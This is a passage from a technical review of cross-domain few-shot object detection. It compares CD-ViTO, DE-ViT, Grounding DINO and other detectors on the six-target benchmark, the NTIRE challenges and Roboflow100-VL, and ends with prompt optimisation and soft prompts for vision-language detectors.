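| CD-ViTO | 29.6 | 60.5 | 44.3 | 30.8 | 22.3 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
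| ViTDet, fine-tuned | 19.4 | 23.4 | 25.6 | 29.4 | 6.5 | 15.8 | 15.6 |
| Distill-cdfsod | 20.5 | 18.1 | 27.3 | 26.5 | 15.5 | 21.1 | 14.5 |

On the older test within COCO, DE-ViT scores 34.0 with ten examples, well above the 5.6 to 19.0 of the earlier methods that Fu and colleagues list, but it averages 5.9 when the domain changes. The shift may not explain the whole drop, because steel defects might be hard for any model to detect, but the drop could not have been predicted from the COCO results alone.

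Adaptation recovers much of the loss, raising the score to 25.2 for fine-tuned DE-ViT and 29.6 for CD-ViTO. CD-ViTO's gain over DE-ViT without fine-tuning is 23.7 points here, but only 1.3 points on the test within COCO. This suggests that the examples mainly help the detector adjust to the new domain, since DE-ViT already handles new classes in familiar scenes.

Detic's 2.2 comes almost entirely from Clipart1k, where the class names are ordinary words. It scores 0.0 on both NEU-DET and UODD. Fine-tuning raises these scores to 16.8 and 14.4, so Detic can learn to detect the objects in these datasets, even though it could not detect them from the class names alone.

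### What the average hides

CD-ViTO has the best average score but is a poor choice for two of the six datasets. On NEU-DET it scores 12.8, against 21.1 for Distill-cdfsod, which is two years older and uses a much smaller network. On UODD it scores 7.0, one of the lowest results listed and less than half of ViTDet's 15.6, so the average would mislead a team choosing a detector to survey scallops. Even the meta-learning and fine-tuning methods that Xiong found inadequate score between 10.8 and 12.1 on UODD at 10 shots.

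Most of CD-ViTO's lead over the older Distill-cdfsod comes from ArTaxOr, which accounts for 42.4 of the 54.7 points summed over the six targets. Without ArTaxOr, CD-ViTO averages 23.4 and Distill-cdfsod 21.0, and fine-tuned DE-ViT falls behind Distill-cdfsod with an average of 20.4.

The effect of adding examples also varies widely between target datasets. From 1 to 10 shots, CD-ViTO's score rises from 21.0 to 60.5 on ArTaxOr but only from 20.3 to 22.3 on DeepFish, where it does not improve after five shots. ViTDet's DeepFish score falls from 9.0 with five shots to 6.5 with ten.

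### What CD-ViTO adds to DE-ViT

Like DE-ViT, CD-ViTO compares image regions with class prototypes. It also fine-tunes the heads that place and classify boxes, and makes three changes to how it builds the prototypes.

The first change makes the stored vectors trainable. DE-ViT keeps its example and background vectors fixed, whereas CD-ViTO uses them as starting values and adjusts them with the ordinary detection losses. The prototype for "inclusion" can then move away from the prototype for "patches", even if DINOv2 gives the two kinds of defect similar features.

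The second change, instance reweighting, gives clear examples more influence on the prototype than unclear ones. A small network scores the K examples of a class and forms a weighted sum. The new prototype is α times a learned transformation of that sum plus (1 − α) times the plain average, with α = 0.7. In the examples that Fu and colleagues show, objects with sharp outlines get higher weights than objects that blend into the background.

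The third, the domain prompter, operates only during training. For a task with N classes, it learns 2N extra vectors, each representing an imaginary domain, and adds them to the class prototypes. One loss keeps the imaginary domains different from one another. A second keeps versions of the same prototype shifted by two different domains more similar to each other than to any other class, and a third trains the classifier to recognise the shifted prototypes. Of the three changes, this one comes closest to preparing the detector for a second shift, but the benchmark cannot test its effect on such a shift because the test images come from the same dataset as the examples.

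Fu and colleagues added each change separately to the fine-tuned DE-ViT. The averages over the six targets are:

| Version, 10 shots | Average mAP | Gain over head tuning alone |
|---|---|---|
| DE-ViT with tuned heads | 25.2 | – |
| with trainable vectors | 28.2 | 3.0 |
| with reweighting | 28.0 | 2.8 |
| with domain prompter | 26.2 | 1.0 |
| with all three (CD-ViTO) | 29.6 | 4.4 |

The separate gains from the three changes add up to 6.8 points, but combining the changes yields 4.4, so their effects partly overlap. Tuning the heads adds far more, accounting for 19.3 of the 23.7 points between DE-ViT and CD-ViTO. The domain prompter helps more at 1 shot, though it slightly lowers the score on UODD.

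In a further experiment, training only the object vectors raised the average by 1.7 points, and training only the background vectors raised it by 2.3. The detector may therefore be learning a good deal about the target's background from its examples. That helps on more images from the same dataset, but the survey team's detector could learn the sand of one bay, which might not help at another site. Nobody ran this experiment with test images from a second site.

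These gains may also be less certain than they appear in the table. In a separate comparison of values for α, Fu and colleagues combined tuned heads, trainable vectors and reweighting, and the detector scored 47.3 on ArTaxOr at their chosen value of 0.7. With either change alone, it scored above 56. Either the settings differed between the two experiments or repeated runs can differ by nine points, which is twice the average gain from all three changes. When α was 0.9, the score dropped to 32.8. Fu and colleagues chose 0.7 using scores on the targets, which a team with ten labels could not do.

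### Style, similar classes and blurred boundaries

Fu and colleagues use three measures to explain the differences between target datasets. Style is the look of the images, such as cartoon or aerial. Inter-class variance (ICV) is meant to capture how much the classes differ. Indefinable boundaries (IB) describes how hard it is to tell an object from its background.

| Target | Style | ICV | IB |
|---|---|---|---|
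| ArTaxOr | photorealistic | small (0.138) | slight |
| Clipart1k | cartoon | large (0.171) | slight (0.80) |
| DIOR | aerial | medium (0.155) | slight (0.72) |
| DeepFish | underwater | one class only | moderate (3.80) |
| NEU-DET | industrial | large (0.183) | significant (4.66) |
| UODD | underwater | small (0.132) | significant (5.01) |

The CD-ViTO paper concludes that style matters least, that small inter-class variance (ICV) does harm that better features can repair, and that blurred boundaries are the hardest problem. On style, it cites DeFRCN, an older few-shot detector, which scores 9.3 at 1 shot on both COCO and DIOR's aerial images. DeFRCN drops to 3.6 on ArTaxOr, whose images are ordinary photographs but whose classes are finely divided. The paper cites CD-ViTO's score of 60.5 on ArTaxOr as evidence that small ICV is manageable.

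The ICV measure supports only weak conclusions. Fu and colleagues compute it from the class names, not from the images, by passing each name through CLIP's text encoder and averaging the dot products between all pairs. Similar names have high dot products, so the formula as printed gives similar classes a large value, although their variance should be small. The paper's introduction gives steel defects as an example of small ICV, but its table lists their ICV as large. Reversing the labels would fix that entry, but it would also imply that Clipart1k's household objects are nearly identical and ArTaxOr's insect orders are very different, which contradicts the rest of the argument.

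The evidence for IB is better. Fu and colleagues asked 100 people to grade ten images from each dataset as easy, somewhat challenging or hard, and weighted these answers 0, 2 and 6. UODD's score of 5.01 means that at least three quarters of the answers for it were "hard".

The IB grades also match the order of CD-ViTO's results. CD-ViTO scores higher on all three targets with slight IB than on DeepFish, and higher on DeepFish than on the two with significant IB. Only 12 of the 720 possible orders of six datasets fit this pattern, so it would arise by chance one time in sixty. Fine-tuned DE-ViT shows the same order.

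Other detectors don't follow this pattern. Distill-cdfsod scores 21.1 on NEU-DET, where people struggled to see the defects, and 18.1 on ArTaxOr, where they saw the animals easily. Fine-tuned Detic has its lowest score on ArTaxOr, and ViTDet has its lowest on DeepFish. If blurred boundaries made a dataset inherently hard, they should lower the scores of all these detectors. IB seems instead to describe what is hard for DE-ViT and the detectors derived from it.

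Fu and colleagues found that fine-tuned Detic beats fine-tuned DE-ViT on the two blurred targets, and they credit Detic's use of text. But Distill-cdfsod, which takes no text input, beats Detic on both targets, and ViTDet, also without text, beats it on UODD. DE-ViT may instead do worse because its image encoder stays frozen, while ViTDet's training changes the entire network. This would fit Lee and colleagues' finding that tuning the whole network helps most in distant domains. It remains a guess because Fu and colleagues could not test it on DE-ViT, whose accuracy collapsed on every target when they also trained its DINOv2 encoder.

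Six datasets are too few to separate three causes. The targets also differ in the number of classes (1 to 20), in crowding (1.2 boxes per image in ArTaxOr, 6.4 in UODD) and in how common their subjects are on the web. A convincing test would vary one factor at a time, for example by photographing the same scallops on both plain and cluttered seabeds.

### What "COCO only" restricts

The rule that detectors train on COCO restricts the boxes they learn from, but they can still benefit from other images. DE-ViT uses features from DINOv2, which was pretrained on large-scale image collections (*FSOD-VFM*, 2026). Detic depends on CLIP's vocabulary. According to Lee and colleagues, even conventional detectors usually start from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The first shift therefore depends on more than the difference between COCO and the target, and for some targets that difference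 may overstate the shift.

Comparing backbones (pretrained image encoders) of different sizes gives some indication of how much this matters. Fu and colleagues ran CD-ViTO with three sizes of DINOv2 at 10 shots.

| DINOv2 size | Average | ArTaxOr | Clipart1k | DIOR | DeepFish | NEU-DET | UODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 22.6 | 42.5 | 29.8 | 23.6 | 21.2 | 12.8 | 5.9 |
| base | 26.9 | 54.8 | 40.4 | 27.4 | 19.5 | 13.1 | 6.2 |
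| large | 29.6 | 60.5 | 44.3 | 30.8 | 22.3 | 12.8 | 7.0 |

Going from the small to the large encoder adds 7.0 points to the average, more than CD-ViTO's three changes together. Nearly all of the gain comes from ArTaxOr, Clipart1k and DIOR, and NEU-DET gains nothing. The larger encoder helps most on ArTaxOr and Clipart1k, which *FSOD-VFM* describes as close to natural images. If a web-scale encoder already represents beetles well, a high score on ArTaxOr is weak evidence of adaptation to objects absent from the encoder's training data. The steel-defect and seabed datasets test this better, and scores on them are low.

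### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Work on this line of COCO-trained detectors has continued, with small gains. *Instance Feature Caching for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (Huang et al., 2025) stores features of the labelled examples in a cache that the detector reads and updates (IFC in the table below). *Less is Better* (Huang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) builds SI-ViTO on CD-ViTO. SI-ViTO blanks out everything outside the labelled boxes, normalises the example vectors, and then shrinks every entry towards zero by a fixed amount ζ, so that entries smaller than ζ become zero. With ζ = 0.1, 0.8 becomes 0.7 and 0.05 becomes 0. The idea is that small entries mostly encode clutter. SI-ViTO also applies a similar filter to candidate regions in the test image and adds a loss that pulls each region towards the prototype of its own class.

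Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Remedying Target-Domain Astigmatism for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection*, report a much larger gain, starting from GLIP.

| Method, 10 shots | Average | ArTaxOr | Clipart1k | DIOR | DeepFish | NEU-DET | UODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-ViTO (2024) | 29.6 | 60.5 | 44.3 | 30.8 | 22.3 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| IFC (2025) | 29.6 | 59.6 | 44.0 | 30.9 | 22.3 | 13.1 | 7.9 |
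| SI-ViTO (2026) | 30.4 | 63.0 | 46.6 | 30.7 | 21.9 | 13.2 | 7.0 |
| GLIP, fine-tuned | 33.9 | 62.0 | 41.0 | 31.1 | 29.3 | 20.6 | 19.6 |
| Jiang and colleagues (2026) | 39.2 | 68.4 | 47.6 | 34.3 | 35.6 | 25.0 | 24.2 |

SI-ViTO scores 0.8 points higher than CD-ViTO at 10 shots, but nearly all of the gain comes from ArTaxOr and Clipart1k, and SI-ViTO still scores 7.0 on UODD. At 1 shot the gain is larger, from 13.9 to 16.3. Differences of a point are hard to interpret without repeated draws of the examples. When Lee and colleagues sampled a fixed number of objects per class, as the six-target benchmark does, the ten-dataset average for plain fine-tuning at 10 shots had a standard deviation of 5.4 across draws. Two methods can be compared more precisely if they use the same examples, but the result may not hold for the ten examples that another team labels.

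Other recent methods try to supplement the few examples. *StyleProto* (Yang and Xie, 2026) recombines the style statistics of the support images to create varied training samples. *Free-Lunch Augmentation by Revisiting Diffusion-Based Data Generation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) adds images from a generative model, which raises fine-tuned DE-ViT from 10.1 to 11.6 at 1 shot. These images also raise ViTDet's average from 5.4 to 6.5 but lower its score on DIOR from 12.9 to 9.6.

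Jiang and colleagues begin by measuring attention distance in a transformer, where attention is the mechanism that lets each patch of an image draw information from other patches. They define the distance as d = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖, where Aᵢⱼ is the attention from patch i to patch j, and pᵢ and pⱼ are their positions. A patch with 90% of its attention one step away and 10% ten steps away has a distance of 1.9. If the split is 80% and 20%, the distance is 2.8. Distances are larger in target domains than in the source domain, and the detector tends to produce too many boxes and make them too big. Jiang and colleagues call this "astigmatism".

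Their remedy has three parts. The first strengthens image features that resemble a class prototype. The second builds a single background prototype from everything outside the labelled boxes and uses it to mark off the background. The third trains that background prototype to match texts of the form "not sofa, not dog". At 5 shots, adding the background prototype raised the average by 1.1 points, then adding the class prototypes raised it by a further 2.1 points and adding the texts by another 1.6.

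It is less clear whether focused attention causes the improvement. Ordinary fine-tuning shortens the attention distance by 0.25% to 1.30%, depending on the dataset, and the new method shortens it by 0.47% to 1.72%. These changes are very small compared with the five-point gain in mAP, and better prototypes could independently raise accuracy and shorten the distance. The background prototype also raises the same doubt as CD-ViTO's trainable background vectors, because a prototype made from sand may describe a reef poorly.

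The 39.2 does not belong in a ranking of COCO-only methods. Li and colleagues designed GLIP to learn from image-text pairs as well as boxes, and fine-tuned GLIP alone beats SI-ViTO by 3.5 points. Jiang and colleagues reran several older methods with the same small backbone, Swin-Tiny. CD-ViTO rose from 29.6 to 33.5 on average and from 7.0 to 17.8 on UODD, even though Swin-Tiny is far smaller than the large DINOv2. The original CD-ViTO's weakness on underwater images therefore seems to come from its frozen features or training recipe rather than from the difficulty of the images themselves. A single score for "CD-ViTO on UODD" also describes only one implementation of the method.

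Results tables for the six targets increasingly mix detectors with very different pretraining. *Prompt-Driven Simulation with Feature Perturbation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) starts from a pretrained Grounding DINO and includes fine-tuned ViTDet among its comparisons. The pretrained detector in *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) averages 20.8 without any examples, which is higher than Distill-cdfsod's 10-shot average. With 10 shots, it reaches 47 to 48.

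## Benchmark experiments with detectors pretrained on web data

A survey team with ten labelled scallops has no reason to use a detector trained only on COCO boxes. Since 2025, several benchmarks have let entrants start from any pretrained model, and the scores are much higher. These benchmarks keep the K-shot protocol, so they still measure m(target→target). However, the first shift may be small or absent if the web data already cover the target's classes.

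### The NTIRE challenges of 2025 and 2026

NTIRE, a workshop on image restoration, has run two public competitions in cross-domain few-shot detection. Teams in the main track could use any training data and any pretrained model, while those in a smaller track could use only COCO as their source dataset. The 2025 test datasets were DeepFruits (fruit), CARPK (cars in car parks, seen from above) and CarDD (car damage, such as scratches). *The Second Challenge on Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection at NTIRE 2026* (Qiu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports the second round, in which the underwater dataset RUOD replaced DeepFruits.

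Both rounds used the same score:

Score = 2 × (mean mAP at 1 shot) + (mean mAP at 5 shots) + (mean mAP at 10 shots),

where each mean covers the three datasets. A perfect detector would score 400, and dividing a score by four gives a weighted average mAP.

| Entry | Year and track | Score | Weighted average mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoveFree (winner) | 2025, open | 231.01 | 57.8 |
| X-Few (winner) | 2025, COCO only | 125.90 | 31.5 |
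| CD-ViTO (baseline) | 2025, COCO only | 91.00 | 22.8 |
| FDUROILab Lenovo (winner) | 2026, open | 217.21 | 54.3 |
| FewShotEverything (winner) | 2026, COCO only | 134.31 | 33.6 |

CARPK accounts for 45 of the 105 points between the two winners of 2025. The COCO-trained baseline scored only 6.8 on CARPK with one example, although COCO includes a car class. The overhead view probably explains part of this low score, and unlabelled cars in the training images may explain more.

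The winning score fell from 231.01 in 2025 to 217.21 in 2026 mainly because one dataset changed, so the drop doesn't mean that detectors got worse. The 2025 winner scored higher on fruit than the 2026 winner did on sea animals, which accounts for about 10 of the 13.8 points. The winners' scores are close on the two datasets that stayed. At 10 shots, for example, they scored 59.0 and 59.2 on CARPK and 48.0 and 48.8 on CarDD.

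The rise in the COCO-only track, from 125.90 to 134.31, is also hard to interpret, because the dataset changed and FewShotEverything used two models that had learned from far more than COCO. It trained its base detector on COCO, but then used Qwen-Image 2.0, an image generator, to make more pictures resembling the labelled ones, and a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) to draw the boxes on them.

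### More examples do not always help

Qiu and colleagues published a table of all nine mAP values for each team in the 2025 round, three each at 1, 5 and 10 shots.

| Entry | DeepFruits | CARPK | CarDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoveFree (winner) | 66.2 / 64.6 / 62.6 | 60.4 / 58.9 / 59.0 | 48.8 / 49.3 / 48.0 |
| AI4EarthLab (second) | 61.2 / 65.4 / 65.4 | 59.2 / 58.1 / 59.0 | 34.2 / 43.9 / 47.0 |
| CD-ViTO (baseline) | 28.0 / 37.4 / 43.6 | 6.8 / 21.3 / 24.0 | 10.1 / 26.5 / 30.0 |

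The baseline improved on every dataset with each increase in the number of examples. But MoveFree lost 3.6 points on DeepFruits from one example per class to ten, while AI4EarthLab gained 12.8 on car damage. At 10 shots, AI4EarthLab had the higher mean, 57.1 to MoveFree's 56.5. MoveFree won mainly because of its 1-shot result on car damage, which accounts for 9.7 of the 15.1 points separating the two teams.

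The most likely explanation is that web pretraining had already covered fruit and cars, so ten examples added little, but had covered scratches and dents poorly, so the detector had to learn them. This is inferred from the scores, but zero-shot results from 2026 support part of it. QiFans, a team in the 2026 round, ran Grounding DINO with class names alone and scored 57.1 on CARPK and 9.1 on CarDD. Fine-tuning on 60 labelled boxes, ten for each of six kinds of damage, then raised the CarDD score to 33.8. Another team, earth-insights, got similar results with SAM 3, a text-prompted segmentation model, which scored over 50 on CARPK and under 10 on CarDD without examples. For DeepFruits, the only evidence is the shape of the curve and how common fruit is in web photographs.

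Chance is another possible cause, because these are single submissions on one draw of examples, and Lee and colleagues found that scores can move by several points between draws. AI4EarthLab also ran hundreds of experiments per round to choose its training settings, using a validation set that it sampled from annotated test data. Some of its rise may therefore come from better settings, which a team with only ten labels would have no way to find.

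A score that barely changes with more examples is hard to interpret by itself. MoveFree's CarDD scores stay between 48.0 and 49.3, even though Grounding DINO, the detector it started from, detects car damage poorly without fine-tuning. MoveFree seems to have learned about as much from one example per class as AI4EarthLab learned from ten. Other scores are flat because the detector was not adapted. The 2026 winner, for example, did no fine-tuning on CARPK in either year. QiFans submitted 36.08 for CarDD at all three shot levels but describes training only on the 10-shot set, so its "1-shot" score seems to come from a model trained on ten examples per class.

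A zero-shot run on the same test images is a better check than the shape of the curve. For the scallop team, a high zero-shot score in the bay would mean that the ten labels contributed little, so it should matter less that they came from the bay when the detector moves to the reef. If most of the accuracy came from the labels, that accuracy could depend more on what the bay looks like.

### Missing labels and the winning method of 2025

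More examples can also do harm when the images contain unlabelled objects. CARPK is an extreme case: two teams in the 2026 round noticed that each of its support images had one labelled car, although many more were visible. If each image showed 40 cars, ten images would supply 10 correct positives and 390 cars that the detector is trained to treat as background. Longer training makes this worse, and teams usually train for longer when they have more examples. FDUROILab Lenovo, for instance, used 30, 50 and 100 batches at 1, 5 and 10 shots on the datasets where it fine-tuned. Scores could therefore fall as the number of shots rises, even if the labelled examples are good.

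As mentioned earlier, the MoveFree team's detector labelled its own training images. French Borelli, a team in the 2026 round, used a version of this self-training. It trained for 100 epochs (passes over the training set) and, from epoch 15, ran the detector on the support images every five epochs. It added boxes above a confidence threshold as new labels, unless they overlapped an existing label with an IoU of 0.70 or more. The team found that without these additional labels, the detector learned to report too few objects.

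Self-training depends on the detector already being mostly right. When QiFans tried it, the team's mAPs on the three datasets totaled 126.6, compared with 155.4 for its final version, which did not use self-training. QiFans attributed the lower total to incorrect labels for the finer kinds of car damage. MoveFree used the same general technique and had the best CarDD results of 2025, so the details matter, but the two teams differ in too many ways to identify which ones.

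MoveFree also changed the architecture for its second round of training. Each decoder layer in Grounding DINO contains a feed-forward network, a small network that processes every candidate region separately. MoveFree replaced this with a mixture of experts, which has one shared feed-forward network that processes every region, three other feed-forward networks, and a router that selects among those three.

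The shared expert starts with the weights from the first round of fine-tuning, while the other three start with those of the original Grounding DINO, so the detector can draw on both adapted and unadapted processing. The second round trains only the experts and the detection head. MoveFree's stated aim was to extract more from scarce data. The design might also protect general knowledge that fine-tuning would otherwise overwrite, but the challenge report gives no scores without the experts or without self-training, so it is unclear how much the experts contributed beyond self-training.

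### The winning method of 2026

FDUROILab Lenovo first augmented the support images by cutting out the labelled objects, flipping, rotating or greying them, resizing them, and pasting them at other positions in the original images. Fine-tuning on these composites exposes the detector to each object in more positions and at more scales, but the backgrounds still come from the same few images. AI4EarthLab had tried a similar technique in 2025 and found that it made few-shot training less stable.

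The second step addresses classification errors, which the team says were common even though its detector found most objects. The team showed each test image to Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model, along with example images of every class, and asked which classes were present in the test image. On RUOD, the team reassigned every detected box to one of the classes the model listed. On CarDD, it only deleted boxes whose class was missing from the list. On CARPK, which has a single class, it removed boxes too large to be cars.

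The team's lead of 24.4 points comes entirely from RUOD, where it scored 57.0 with one example per class and the next best entry scored 39.6. On the other two datasets together, the runner-up did slightly better. The team's RUOD score rose only to 58.1 with ten examples per class, which suggests that much of it comes from what the models learned about sea animals in pretraining. This is hard to confirm without results from a version that leaves out Qwen3-VL.

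The team's 2025 entry, which came fourth, used a similar method with an older, smaller vision-language model. The team's CARPK scores in the two years, both without fine-tuning, differ by at most about a quarter of a point, so it may well have used the same detector. Its 1-shot score on CarDD rose from 35.1 to 45.2, probably because of the bigger model and the example images in the prompt, though other settings may have changed as well.

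The choice of class names alone can greatly change zero-shot accuracy. QiFans raised Grounding DINO's zero-shot score on the underwater dataset RUOD from 11.2 to 23.4 by adding descriptive synonyms, such as "sea cucumber" for the class "holothurian". The same approach lowered its CARPK score from 57.1 to 41.0, because extra words for "car" produced false alarms. Part of the apparent visual shift in underwater images therefore comes from a mismatch between the dataset's class names and the language of the web.

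Many of these choices depend on the dataset, and some teams used test scores to make them. SAIDA chose prompts for each dataset and shot level partly based on the evaluation server's feedback. Manifold submitted results from several stages of training and kept those with the highest server scores. A survey team has no such server, so the published scores are optimistic estimates of what it could achieve with the same methods.

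### Domain-RAG

The organisers used Domain-RAG as the baseline for the 2026 open track, although their results table contains no score for it. Domain-RAG adds artificial training images in three stages. It searches a large image collection for backgrounds that resemble the target domain, uses them to guide an image generator in producing new backgrounds, and places the original labelled objects into these scenes. None of these stages requires further training, and the resulting images can be used with any detector.

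Several teams made synthetic training images by placing objects on generated backgrounds. NJUST-KMG, which came third, found this most useful in the 1-shot setting, where the real examples cover the least of the target domain. AIRCAS MILab added a filter because some of the backgrounds did not suit the objects.

Of the methods in these challenges, Domain-RAG comes closest to preparing a detector for a second shift, because it separates the object from its surroundings. A detector trained on a scallop against twenty different seabeds is less likely to rely on yellow sand. But Domain-RAG is designed to produce backgrounds typical of the target domain, so a team with images from the bay would mostly get more bay backgrounds. The team would have to request reef scenes, and the generated reefs may lack the sponges that cause the misses.

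### Roboflow100-VL

With only three test datasets per year, results depend a lot on chance. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) brings together 100 datasets from Roboflow Universe, a site where people share labelled images for practical tasks. Together they have 564 classes, 164,149 images and about 1.36 million boxes.

The selection favours concepts that are rare on the web. Robicheaux and colleagues removed datasets with common classes and looked for class names that a detector cannot easily interpret, such as medical terms, acronyms and volleyball actions. They checked the labels by hand and redrew many of them, which took 1,693 hours. Each dataset comes with a 10-shot training split and written instructions for each class, which GPT-4o drafted and people corrected.

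This selection has a large effect on scores. Grounding DINO scored 49.2 zero-shot on ODinW-13, an older benchmark from the same website, but only about 16 on Roboflow100-VL. The table shows how Grounding DINO's accuracy varies by domain and how much it gains from ten examples per class. YOLOv8s, a small conventional detector, was trained on the same examples, while LW-DETR, also conventional, was trained on the full training sets.

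| Domain | Grounding DINO, zero-shot | Grounding DINO, 10-shot | YOLOv8s, 10-shot | LW-DETR, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | 21.8 | 31.8 | 15.8 | 55.2 |
| Documents | 7.9 | 29.6 | 25.9 | 59.1 |
| Flora and fauna | 28.2 | 40.8 | 25.9 | 57.0 |
| Industrial | 10.3 | 37.5 | 26.5 | 68.5 |
| Medical | 2.1 | 17.9 | 15.2 | 52.5 |
| Sports | 13.0 | 33.1 | 18.4 | 56.5 |
| Other | 18.1 | 32.6 | 22.3 | 59.9 |
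| All 100 datasets | 15.7 | 33.3 | 23.4 | 59.4 |

Ten examples roughly double Grounding DINO's average. The gain is largest for industrial images (27.2 points) and smallest for aerial images (10.0 points), where class names already worked fairly well. In the NTIRE results, too, examples helped most on the class that the detector could not find by name.

Web pretraining gives the smallest advantage in the domains it covers least. With the same ten examples, Grounding DINO beats YOLOv8s by about 15 points or more on aerial, flora and fauna, and sports images, but by only 3.7 on documents and 2.7 on medical scans, the two domains with the lowest zero-shot scores. A team working with unusual images will therefore probably see a smaller advantage from a pretrained detector than the average across domains.

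More labels still help. When Robicheaux and colleagues trained YOLOv8s on a tenth of each full training set, it averaged 41.3, compared with 33.3 for Grounding DINO with ten examples per class. The two scored almost the same on flora and fauna, at 41.5 and 40.8, but on medical images YOLOv8s scored 31.1 and Grounding DINO 17.9.

The training splits have the missing-label problem too, because each image has complete labels for only some of the classes. A modified training loss deals with this by treating a region as a negative example of a class only in images where that class has complete labels. A loss of this kind raised the scores of the three YOLOv8 models by 1.5 to 2.7 points.

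The ten examples are not a random sample either. Robicheaux and colleagues drew several candidate sets for each class and chose the one with the largest average box, because large, unobstructed objects make better examples. In a test on nuImages, a driving dataset, this raised Detic's 5-shot score from 16.6 to 16.9. This selection probably makes the examples less representative of the difficult cases. In the two-site example, where most misses at both sites are encrusted scallops, a preference for clear examples would make the ten even less likely to include one.

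### How far scores vary between runs

Robicheaux and colleagues trained YOLOv8s ten times on every dataset, each time with a different random seed for the initial weights and image augmentation. The standard deviation was 0.3 points for the average over all 100 datasets, but about 2.4 points for a typical dataset. If the variation is roughly normal, two single runs would have to differ by about 6.5 points on one dataset, or 0.9 points on the 100-dataset average, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

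These figures reflect only the variation from training, since all ten runs used the same labelled examples. The choice of examples adds further variation, which Lee and colleagues measured. A team that labels ten objects once and trains once faces both kinds, so the published mAP for a similar domain is a rough guide to its own.

### Competitions on the 20-dataset subset

Robicheaux and colleagues also ran a competition in 2025 on Roboflow20-VL, a subset of 20 datasets. Ten teams beat the best baseline, a fine-tuned Grounding DINO that scored 33.3 mAP.

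| Entry, 10-shot | All | Industrial | Flora and fauna | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, fine-tuned | 33.3 | 37.8 | 45.6 | 23.3 |
| BEATON (winner) | 50.1 | 62.3 | 55.8 | 42.8 |
| FDUROILab | 49.6 | 61.7 | 56.4 | 42.2 |
| NJUST-KMG | 48.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 | 42.1 |

BEATON started from an unpublished detector trained on five million selected web images and then on a million examples labelled with the help of a vision-language model. It also used self-training, image augmentation, better text prompts and a separate image resolution for each dataset. Pretraining alone is unlikely to explain BEATON's result, because FDUROILab came within half a point of it using a public version of Grounding DINO, strong augmentation and a vision-language model that corrected class names. Careful adaptation evidently matters a great deal with ten examples per class, even in medical imaging, where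 the zero-shot baseline scored 0.4.

Roboflow's *Foundational Few-Shot Object Detection Challenge at CVPR 2026* (2026) announced a new round on the same 20 datasets, open from 20 February to 31 May 2026. The overall track kept the 2025 rules, which allow any pretrained model and any training data except the benchmark itself. A new second track bars gradient-based fine-tuning, so teams can adapt a model only through its prompt.

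### Searching for a better prompt

Prompting is often the only way to adapt commercial vision-language models, since their owners do not release the weights. Putting the labelled images directly into the prompt is the obvious method, but it often fails. Gare, Peri and colleagues (2026) tested it on Roboflow20-VL in *DetPO*. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 11.4 with class names and written instructions, and 7.0 when they added example images. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the images raised the score slightly, from 23.0 to 23.9.

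DetPO uses the training images to improve a written description of each class. The model first describes the labelled objects and what distinguishes them from the other classes. It then runs as a detector on the same images. DetPO shows the model its most confident false alarms and most badly missed objects beside a correct example. The model names the relevant differences or similarities and rewrites the description. Most of the improvement comes in the first six or so rounds. DetPO then tries several variants and keeps the one that scores best on a small validation set.

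In a volleyball example from Gare and colleagues, the first description of an action included the words "black jersey" because the players in the labelled images wore black. A missed player in another colour led the model to remove that condition, and a false alarm led it to add that the player must be jumping. The first error illustrates what can go wrong under a second shift, since the description included a detail specific to the example images. Another training image exposed the error here, but if every example had shown a black jersey, the condition would have remained. A person reading the prompt could still have noticed and deleted it, whereas nobody can inspect the weights of a fine-tuned detector in this way.

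DetPO can also add confidence scores, which vision-language models don't supply unless prompted to. In an optional final step, it draws each predicted box on the image and asks the model whether the box contains an object of the predicted class. The score is p(yes)/(p(yes) + p(no)), where p is the model's probability of giving that answer. This step takes one extra query per box and reduces false alarms, but it also causes the detector to miss more real objects.

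| Method on Roboflow20-VL | All | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (30 billion parameters), class names and instructions | 11.9 | 0.7 |
| with DetPO | 19.4 | 0.1 |
| with DetPO and the extra confidence step | 21.6 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, class names, instructions and images | 23.8 | 2.6 |
| with DetPO and the extra confidence step | 26.3 | 3.9 |
| Grounding DINO, fine-tuned | 33.4 | 23.3 |

Prompt search helps the weaker model far more. Gemini 3 Pro gains 2.5 points, compared with 1.8 from GEPA, a general-purpose prompt optimiser. Grounding DINO, a much smaller model, outperforms both models once fine-tuned, but Gare and colleagues expect later generations of vision-language models to overtake it.

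The medical column shows the limits of the approach. A description can only direct a model towards distinctions it can already make, and both models have zero-shot scores close to zero on these scans. Fine-tuning on the ten examples raised Grounding DINO's score from 0.4 to 23.3, so the examples do contain useful information, but a better description cannot convey it to the model.

### Soft prompts and low-rank tuning

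A soft prompt, which is a form of prompt tuning, adds a few trained vectors to the input instead of rewriting the text or changing the model's weights. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) compares soft prompts with low-rank updates on Roboflow20-VL, using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The soft prompt has one to three vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 7,168 numbers on average across the datasets.

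In tests on a smaller group of datasets, placing the vectors between the image and the text gave an average of 10.0 mAP, compared with 8.4 at the start of the input and 6.7 for the worst arrangement. Vectors in the middle can use information from the whole image and influence how the model processes every word that follows. The best starting value was the vector for a space character, which hardly changes the prompt, so training begins from the model's normal behaviour.

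| Adaptation of Qwen3-VL (8 billion parameters), 10-shot | Trained numbers | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 0 | 11.3 |
| DetPO | 0 | 12.5 |
| Soft prompt | 7,168 | 14.2 |
| Low-rank update, rank 64 | 174.6 million | 14.2 |
| Low-rank update, rank 128 | more | 13.6 |

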